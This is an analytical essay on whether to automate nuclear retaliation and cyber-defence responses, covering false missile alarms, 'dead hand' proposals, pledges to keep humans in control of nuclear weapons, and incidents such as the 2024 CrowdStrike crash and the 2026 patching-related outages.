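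Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, did not consider launch under attack a long-term solution. Fred Iklé, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan, called it "hair trigger and irresponsible" but lost the argument. According to Davis, most strategists deplored relying on it but wanted to keep the capability, and it became the default in practice whatever policymakers intended.

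Eisenhower had insisted that commanders know an attack had occurred before they retaliated. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that this safeguard weakened once launch under attack entered the war plans in the late 1970s. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) reproduces a passage in which Blair described the process as "going to war by checklist". Lewis doubted that "hair trigger" was a helpful phrase but shared Blair's worry about how commanders would perform under such stress.

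Davis would instead start by assuming that the United States could reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise attack, which would leave time to deliberate and, if necessary, establish who was now president. Launch under attack would remain an option only under extreme alert, and never the default. Davis credits Blair and former senator Sam Nunn, among others, with many of these ideas. The plan depends heavily on whether Winnefeld is right about successors. If a successor could not give a valid order within those hours, a president who expected to die would still feel pressure to fire.

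### How often the warnings were false

Early-warning systems produced 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States between 1977 and 1984, according to a widely repeated count that the Center for Defense Information published in 1986. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article against launch on warning, cites the count and adds that more than 5 per cent of the indications were serious enough to need a second look.

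The total is less alarming than it looks because it counts the short telephone conferences that duty officers at several command posts held whenever a sensor detected a possible launch. Satellites detect launches by the heat of rocket engines, and other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can look similar. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes the same procedure for any missile launch that the sensors picked up, threatening or not. Hart and Goldwater's figures for January 1979 to June 1980 show that few of these events went any further.

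| Type of conference | Reason for calling it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | An event that was not a threatening or ambiguous launch, or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | A detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | A possible threat that needed more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | A persistent threat, with the president taking part | 0 |

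The famous count of 20,784 averages about 2,600 a year, in line with these conferences. Its 5 per cent would be about 130 a year, close to the rate of possible threats in early 1980. So the count probably consists mostly of routine checks, and very few of the 20,784 would have looked like the start of a war.

The four serious cases had different causes. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. In November a simulated attack entered NORAD's computers. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles for training, and one seemed to be on an unusual path. The fourth case, on 3 June 1980, involved no missile or rocket. The times below are Washington time, and the surviving records differ by about a minute.

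| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screens show two missiles from submarines, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:29 | With the screens clear, the crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | The screens show 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screens show 200 missiles from submarines |
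| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | The officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, different command posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce.

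Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. Hart and Goldwater found that the duty officer called the more senior conference to end the incident. The Pacific aircraft then took off under the conference's standard procedures. According to the senators, NORAD had already confirmed by then that there was no threat.

Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", because people would check the data. They did so on 3 June, and everything they ordered was easy to reverse. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger, that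 a real attack might follow a burst of stray data while staff at the command posts were still looking for the fault.

### Deciding under attack

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes giving the president a middle option between firing at once and doing nothing, called "decide under attack". On an uncertain warning, the president would order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that had already taken off and any land-based missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the order would stand if the attack was real and the president died.

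Winnefeld was trying to keep a president from hesitating over a real attack or launching missiles because of a false alarm. A delayed order makes both less likely, and it allows a president who survives a real attack to change the response as the facts become clearer. The president could still launch immediately if the warning was certain. Recallable bombers already offer something similar, but they carry only a small part of the American force and are rarely on alert.

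The danger is an order that nobody can cancel. Winnefeld writes that this would require a false warning and a presidential order to coincide with the collapse of the command system, or with the president's incapacity and no successor at hand. The odds may not be as minuscule as Winnefeld suggests, because the failures could share a cause. Winnefeld accepts that a cyberattack might create a false warning, and the same attack might cut the lines needed to recall the order.

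A delayed order would also tempt presidents to use it more often. Take the earlier example, with *C* at 20, *L* at 100 and no other fallback, and suppose that a recall fails once in 100 attempts. A wrong order then has an expected harm of only 0.2, and the threshold for giving one falls from 0.17 to 0.002. If an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, a president who would have waited before should now give the order. The chance of launching by mistake on that alarm rises from zero to about 1 per cent. Giving the order is still the better choice on these numbers, because it protects against the much larger loss. But the safety of the scheme then depends on the recall, which nobody could fully test in advance.

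Unlike Perimeter, the scheme does not require a nuclear explosion first. Adding that condition would remove much of the risk from a failed recall. Winnefeld insists, however, that the United States tell its enemies about the option, which Moscow did not do with Perimeter.

### American policy in 2026

The United States has not publicly adopted Winnefeld's proposal or renounced launch under attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the Pentagon chose in 2026 to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review, the last of which dates from 2022. The changes officials have described concern targets and weapons more than how long a president has to decide.

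Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, reportedly wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be fired. The association, which campaigns for arms control, supports that part of his position. It argues that this ability pushes Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, for fear of losing their forces. If so, dropping the requirement would reduce the pressure on them to launch early, as a survivable command system does for an American president.

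The review also calls for more ways to use nuclear weapons in a regional war. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Colby has told the Senate the Pentagon is increasing the president's nuclear options. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, said the aim was to make enemies less willing to consider using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) questions whether the United States will rely more on threats to use nuclear weapons first.

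Regional wars may bring back some of the haste. A Nautilus Institute study (2026) of a partly declassified Strategic Command instruction on missile warning found that, in regional warning, the military accepts possible false alarms in return for more time to alert forces. Of the two errors Schelling described, missing an attack and imagining one, the military has leaned towards the second in this case.

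The US government keeps secret whether any American commander still holds the kind of authority Eisenhower gave. Blair's research indicated that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. When a government panel released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, it withheld part of the text, apparently because the Defense Department's representative objected that some of it related to war plans still in effect.

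## Whether insecure nuclear states hand more to machines

Leaders who doubt their fallback may have more reason to automate than those who trust it and can wait. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) applied this idea to AI and other autonomous systems, arguing that a country is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears that an attack would destroy its ability to retaliate. Horowitz restated the hypothesis in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), after two years at the Pentagon working on emerging military technology. The more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it should be to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

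How much a government automates depends on whether it fears a missed attack more than a false alarm. A state that could still retaliate after being hit loses relatively little if its warning system misses an attack, so it can let people take time to check warnings. If a state's missiles or leaders would not survive, it must detect the attack in time, and it will accept more false alarms and more automation to do that.

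This is the (1 − *s*)*L* term of the earlier rule. Stanislav Petrov, who judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 false, later put the odds that it was real at 50/50. In the earlier example, a leader who shared that estimate should fire if there is no fallback, since the threshold for firing is 0.17, but wait if there is a fallback with a 0.9 chance of surviving, which raises the threshold to 0.67. A government that automates its response has to choose the threshold in advance, and an insecure government will choose a low one.

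The hypothesis covers only dangerous uses of automation. Horowitz and colleagues had in mind automated early warning that speeds up a response, uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers or submarines, weapons that pick their own targets, and launch procedures with less human involvement. Other uses could help a country wait before responding. Software could sift sensor data faster, giving leaders more time, or keep communications working after an attack. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, likewise thought that AI could make second-strike forces more resilient. An insecure state might therefore use AI to strengthen its fallback instead of replacing human judgement, and the hypothesis does not predict which it would choose.

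### Predictions for particular countries

Horowitz applies the idea to four countries.

| Country | Position | Expected attitude to automation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Confident that it could retaliate | Little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks |
| Russia | Weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so more reliant on nuclear weapons early in a conflict | Interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers |
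| North Korea | Sees itself as highly vulnerable | More tempted than secure states |
| Pakistan | May see itself as highly vulnerable | Perhaps more tempted than secure states |

Statements by American officers have mostly fit the hypothesis. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew because "I like the man in the loop". A Russian air force general, by contrast, said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. In 2018 Vladimir Putin confirmed that Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and presented it as an answer to American missile defences.

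Poseidon is weaker evidence than it seems that insecure nuclear states hand more to machines. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that at its reported top speed it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and it can hit only targets near a coast. They therefore expected it to add little to Russia's ability to retaliate. They also found no evidence that it could choose its own target. Russia seems willing to send a nuclear weapon to sea without a crew, but letting software decide to launch one would be a much larger step.

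The prediction for Russia also differs from the hypothesis in that it relies on weak conventional forces rather than on doubt that nuclear weapons would survive an attack. A country with poor conventional forces may depend heavily on its nuclear weapons and still be quite sure they would survive. Horowitz states an expectation about North Korea and Pakistan but describes no programme that would confirm it.

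China may be a better case. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried most about failing to detect a sudden disarming strike, while American officials worried most about false alarms. China was investing heavily in AI to help its forces recognise an attack sooner, as the hypothesis predicts for early warning. But Arceneaux considered China the slowest country to give lower commanders the ability to fire. A government that automates its warning because it feels insecure may still keep the launch decision at the top.

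### Why nobody has tested it

Horowitz says there is not yet evidence on whether insecure nuclear states hand more to machines. Militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, and there is too little experience to support even a weak claim about its effect on stability. Horowitz expects to learn in the years ahead how much a state's confidence in its second strike shapes its choices about AI. Simulated crises played by language models cannot show which governments would give AI authority, because they test only what a model does once it has it.

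Perimeter is the obvious historical case, but Horowitz and colleagues already knew about it when they proposed the hypothesis, so it illustrates the hypothesis without testing it.

They also describe an earlier Soviet use of computers that turned out worse. The KGB built a program called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", to compare Soviet and American strength and identify when the Soviet Union would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what the leadership already believed. The program's assessments then made an insecure government more fearful, including around a NATO exercise in 1983 that Moscow may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. In the terms of the rule, the program inflated *p*, and a better fallback would not have corrected the estimate.

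Autocracy could also explain why a state hands more to machines, which makes the effect of insecurity harder to test. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own officers and may like a system that cannot disobey or join a coup. Russia and North Korea, the states Horowitz expects to be tempted, are both autocracies. If either automates, outsiders will struggle to tell whether its leader feared an American first strike or his own generals. An insecure democracy or a secure autocracy would be a more informative case.

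A ruler has reason to want people who can act in his place if he fears a foreign attack, but has reason to get rid of them if he fears a coup.

New technology can also change a country's confidence in its second strike. AI might help a rival track mobile missile launchers and submarines, which would make a secure country less secure. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. An attacker would have to follow every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved, and watching the oceans closely enough would take advances in batteries and sensors as well as in AI. However, a government that wrongly believed its submarines could be tracked would feel the same pressure as if they could.

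### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two specialists who taught nuclear strategy to the Air Force, make the best-known argument for automating American retaliation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They start from how long a president would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to about 30 minutes or less. Lowther and McGiffin expect hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at least five times the speed of sound, to leave perhaps six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

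They argue that deterrence requires an enemy to believe that the United States can detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order. If the president no longer has time to do this, the enemy may stop believing it. They propose that the president approve a set of responses in advance, and that an AI system detect the attack, select the appropriate response and order it.

Lowther and McGiffin's system would go much further than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions and, by most accounts, left the decision to officers. Their system would act on its own assessment of an incoming threat, which makes it a clear example of preemptive autonomy, although the president would have chosen the possible responses beforehand.

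Their article is less committed to the idea than its title suggests. They write that whether the United States builds such a system is not their main concern, and that they mostly want planners to take shrinking decision time seriously. Before they reach AI, they consider three other options:

- Build forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways.
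- Strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent.
- Place American missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders face the same lack of time and agree to arms control.

The second-strike hypothesis would favour building more survivable forces. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of the country's leaders. It would also mean redesigning a modernization programme that was already due to cost $494 billion over a decade. The expense is a serious objection, but the deaths are not a reason to choose automation instead, because a faster launch would not prevent them either. Automation would save those lives only if it deterred the attack, and Lowther and McGiffin accept that a robust second strike could also do that.

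They also don't weigh the missile submarines that the United States already has, which would not have to fire within six minutes to survive. Someone would still have to give the submarines the order, and Winnefeld's doubts about presidential successors show that this gap in authority is real. A better-prepared successor or a delayed order that the president could cancel would address it without letting software judge whether an attack was under way.

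Automation would also help little against weapons that are hard to detect, because an AI system cannot respond to a stealthy missile that no sensor has picked up. Horowitz suggests that when sensors do work, AI might recognise a launch sooner and so give the president more time to think. The president could have that benefit without giving the system any power to launch weapons.

Nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train an AI on, so engineers would have to rely on simulations. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge this and concede that AI "is no panacea". During the false alarm of June 1980, officers realised within minutes that the numbers on their screens made no sense. A program could check for some of the same contradictions, perhaps faster, but only if its designers had foreseen that kind of failure or it had learned from similar ones.

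In reply to the proposal, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that strengthening second-strike forces could reduce the incentive to automate, "at least for defensive purposes". They added the qualification because they had found some evidence of another motive.

### Automation as a threat

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, one driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might make a threat more believable in a similar way, since the prospect of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching.

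Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this with three survey experiments in Britain and registered their predictions in advance. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangements.

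The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| Threats shown | One version per person | One version per person, with milder wording | Both versions, in random order |
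| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, automation made some people more cautious: 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat under Putin's control. But it did not make the threat overwhelming, since between 42 and 47 per cent supported using force whichever threat they read.

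Schwartz and Horowitz expected people to back down because they found the automated threat more believable, but the results do not clearly support that explanation. Members of the public in the second study found the threat more believable but were not significantly more willing to back down. The members of Parliament were more willing to back down, even though they did not find the threat more believable.

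Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and a small chance of nuclear war is worth avoiding even if the best guess has not changed. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. Each politician also saw both threats, which made the contrast obvious. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design because so few politicians took part, and they cite research suggesting that it is sound.

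An automated threat might also provoke its target into rearming. The first study found that the automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending, or make Russia seem significantly more threatening, compared with the threat under Putin's control. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, did find increases in both when it compared the automated threat with a vaguer one that never mentioned nuclear weapons. The provocation may come mostly from the explicit nuclear threat, with automation adding little.

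These experiments measured how the target of a threat might respond, not whether any leader would give up control to make one, and leaders have good reasons not to. But if automation does bring an advantage in a crisis, secure states can gain it as well as insecure ones. The leader in the scenario is trying to keep NATO out of a war he started, and a better fallback would not remove that motive, since nothing in the scenario suggests that he fears losing his ability to retaliate.

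The threat is frightening because nobody can call it off, so a fallback authority with the power to do that might even weaken it. A government that wants to look committed therefore has a reason to remove its own means of stopping a launch, or at least to say that it has. It also has to tell its enemy that it has done this, whereas Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders while remaining secret.

Convincing the enemy would be difficult. A government is very unlikely to share its launch software, since an enemy could search the code for weaknesses, and the government could gain much of the advantage by bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz think reasonable suspicion might be enough to make an opponent consider backing down. The second study gives a slight hint that doubt matters. It left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and without it the effect on willingness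 to back down was no longer significant. But the two studies used separate samples, so the difference could be chance.

Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest way for a nuclear state to avoid being trapped by an automated threat, but their results give this little support. Britain already has missile submarines and sealed letters to their commanders, yet its politicians were more inclined to give way.

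### Promises to keep humans in control

Several governments have promised not to hand nuclear decisions to AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep people involved in every step essential to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States in a joint statement of nuclear principles that July.

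On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement covers less than the American promise, which also applies to the information that reaches the president. The Lima wording would allow an AI system to write the warning report as long as a person made the decision.

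The agreement between Biden and Xi not to give AI control over nuclear weapons took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington research institute. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the agreement did not arise from any fear that either country was about to give AI that control.

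Wider agreements have had mixed support. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, 60 of about 100 countries backed a non-binding pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but China did not, as GZERO Media reported in *China's nuclear noncommitment*. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, China and the United States declined to join a broader declaration on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

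The two countries have continued to talk directly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

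The only source AsiaOne gives for the agreement is Bessent, whose descriptions varied. He said at one point that it covered "any military decisions", and at others that it covered only "major" actions or operations. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

Russia has made no such promise, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to sign, because an automatic trigger is more valuable to a government that fears decapitation. If so, the promises will come mainly from countries that were unlikely to automate anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding treaty among more nuclear powers, with each country also writing it into its own law. They admit that checking compliance might be impossible, but they think a country would face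 more serious consequences for breaking a formal promise.

A promise of human involvement also leaves open how much the human does. Perimeter's bunker crew would fit Bessent's description, though they might have had little information beyond the system's own readings. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues point out that in both cases people made the final decision to fire, trusting the system's mistaken signals.

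## Cyber defence, where waiting has a cost of its own

Governments may promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but software on computer networks already acts before anyone has read the alert. The case for allowing this is stronger than in nuclear command because much of the danger in cyber defence is *D*, the harm from delay, and no fallback authority reduces it.

### How fast intrusions spread

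Security companies often measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026), whose security software runs on its customers' computers. The company says this was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds. In a later report on threat hunting, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

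Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the figure does not show how soon the damage follows. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

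People are much slower than this, mostly because they don't know anything is wrong. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted 14 days before anyone detected it, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. An automatic response shortens the time between an alert and an action, but it can't help with an intrusion that sets off no alert. It matters most when an alert comes early and an analyst would need half an hour to read it, rule out an innocent explanation and get approval, because the average criminal group reaches a second machine within that time.

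Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, and their figures come from their own cases. CrowdStrike also reports that activity by customers' AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an agent doing its job. If more of the alarms are false, a system that acts on all of them will interrupt more legitimate work.

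### Which actions defenders can reverse

Security products can isolate a suspect machine or disable a user's account without waiting for an analyst, and many computers install patches automatically. Some of these actions are easier to undo than others.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine from the network | Reconnect it | Work the machine should have done in the meantime |
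| Revoking a user's credentials | Restore the account or issue new credentials | Time, for the people and programs locked out |
| Filtering suspicious web traffic | Remove the filter | Legitimate requests that it blocked |
| Taking a website offline | Put it back | Services that visitors needed, and occasionally content |
| Installing a patch | Remove it, or roll the machine back to a checkpoint | Everything the machine does, if it no longer starts |

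The first four actions stop something from happening, much as pausing an AI model does. A patch changes the machine itself and may break the software needed to remove the patch.

Defenders used several of these actions in October 2026, after AI helped researchers find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. OpenAI had worked with researchers and security companies for two months to prepare for the disclosure. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October. At 3:02 a.m. UTC that day, Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, had begun filtering out attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). One company could therefore give many sites some protection before their operators installed anything.

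The FBI advised operators to take their websites offline if they could not update them immediately, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026). Japan's prime minister gave similar advice. The Japanese government took down parts of some of its own sites "just to be safe", as its chief cabinet secretary put it, although it had received no reports of damage. Scribner's *Black October* (2026) reported that dozens of sites around the world went offline briefly.

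The rule predicts this when an action is easy to reverse. In the earlier example, with a perfect fallback, *C* at 20 and *D* at 30, the threshold for acting early was 0.40. If a few hours offline reduce *C* to 1, the threshold falls to 0.03, so even an unlikely attack justifies the shutdown. Going offline did have a drawback, since some content was still missing when the Finnish government's website came back.

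The alarm was also justified. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that by 27 October researchers and CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, had confirmed successful attacks through the flaws. Until then, security experts had been criticised because the threats they warned of were slow to appear.

People decided to take the websites down, so the shutdowns were early action but not preemptive autonomy. Cloudflare's filter comes closer to preemptive autonomy, because staff chose the rules but the software then blocked individual requests without human approval.

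### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's software had earlier caused one of the largest computer failures on record. Its Falcon program runs partly in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so that it can start early and monitor everything else. In 2024, customers could choose to stay one or two releases behind the latest version of the program. But the small files that Falcon used to recognise new threats went to all customers at once, even those who had chosen to stay behind, because such a file is of little use if it arrives after the attack.

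At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of this kind. The file required the program to examine a 21st piece of data when the program had supplied only 20. The program tried to read memory beyond those 20 and crashed, and because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's automatic check for bad files had an error and let this one through. Earlier files had not exposed the mismatch because they never made the program look at the 21st item.

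CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. They were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. They crashed again whenever they started, usually before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start most of them in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, and some administrators had stored the keys on servers that had crashed as well. After about ten days, the number of affected customers' Windows machines online was back to 99 per cent of its usual level.

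CrowdStrike could correct its mistakes remotely, but only on machines that could start. The fallback failed along with the machines it depended on, just as one attack could kill both a president and a deputy in the same building. No attacker was involved, but the threat of attack was the reason CrowdStrike had sent the files to everyone without first trying them on a small group.

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose how soon they receive them. It also made the program check how many pieces of data it has before reading them. Microsoft now requires its security partners to release updates gradually, and has worked with them on moving their products out of the kernel, where a crash does the most harm. It also added quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that cannot start download a repair. This restores a remote fallback if the computer's recovery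 software still works and can reach the network.

The earlier rule misses this kind of failure, because it counts a cost for acting early only if the alarm is false. A faulty update does damage even when the threat is real. Suppose that the action itself goes wrong with probability *q*, at a cost *F*. Acting early then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* + *qF*, and it is the cheaper choice only if

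*p* > (*C* + *qF*) / (*C* + (1 − *s*)*L* + *D*)

Suppose an update does almost no harm if it was unnecessary, with *C* at 1, *D* at 30 and a perfect fallback. If the update never fails, the threshold is 0.03. If it has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that causes a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.35. If the company sends the update to 1 per cent of its customers first and stops if their machines crash, a failure causes a loss of only 10, and the threshold falls to about 0.04. But the other 99 per cent of customers suffer some of *D* while they wait. How long each stage should last depends on how quickly a bad update causes visible problems. The file of July 2024 crashed machines almost at once, so even a short trial would probably have caught it.

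### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of failures hit large organisations within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes what each organisation had disclosed.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools worldwide | Failed server upgrade, traced to a defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
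| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | Network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | Software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures, which were delayed | System outage |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, app store and support services | Internal update |
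| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | Technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal network for classified communication | Scheduled maintenance |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said there was no sign of malicious activity, though the bureau would keep looking.

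The government's earlier statements had been less consistent. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had suggested on television that AI might have caused flights to be grounded, citing conversations with unnamed technology executives. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Mullin told the committee he was 98 per cent confident that foreign adversaries had not hacked the system.

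Grantham-Philips and colleagues described organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and noted that patching can cause failures. Patching the PHP flaws had already led to some limited outages. On the day the NSA's network failed, American authorities also urged organisations to fix a flaw that a security company had found with AI's help in Java, another widely used programming language. Clayton told the committee that the rate of patching and upgrading was rising.

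Only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that ties it to this race. Clayton said that after the PHP alert in October, some systems, including at the NSA, had "not come back up" as expected when staff patched them. The NSA's own statement did not mention PHP and described "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source familiar with the outage who backed Clayton's account, but reports that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability involved. Clayton's reference to the October alert, however, points to the flaws that AI helped find.

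Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. It did not explain what its network fix was for, so it is unclear whether the fix was a security patch.

Even the NSA case is weak evidence that haste caused the failure. The network went down nearly four weeks after the PHP patch came out, during work the agency had scheduled. People may have rushed the patch within that schedule, but no public evidence shows that they did, or that software installed it without a human decision. The outage shows that a fix for a real flaw can disable the system it is meant to protect.

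The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The agency staggered its employees' arrival times because logging in put the most strain on the recovering network. It said several layers of redundancy kept its most important systems fully operational. At least for those systems, the NSA apparently had a fallback that did not depend on the part that failed, unlike the machines that crashed in 2024.

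Mullin proposed asking companies to warn customers before large upgrades so that customers could prepare. With notice, customers could test their backups or put off risky work. But attackers may also learn from advance notice of a security patch that there is a flaw to look for. The group that prepared for the PHP disclosure had tried to reduce sites' exposure before the details became public.

### Backups, containment and patches

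Backups are most useful against ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to decrypt them. If a company has tested its backups and they will survive the attack, it can lose a machine and restore it later, so it has time to check a doubtful alert before shutting down a factory. In the rule, these backups raise *s*.

Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups deliberately attacked backups and the systems that control logins and virtual machines, so that victims had to pay or rebuild. A company that has only practised recovering from ordinary faults will probably overestimate its chances of recovering from such an attack. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the company's normal login system and in storage that nobody can alter.

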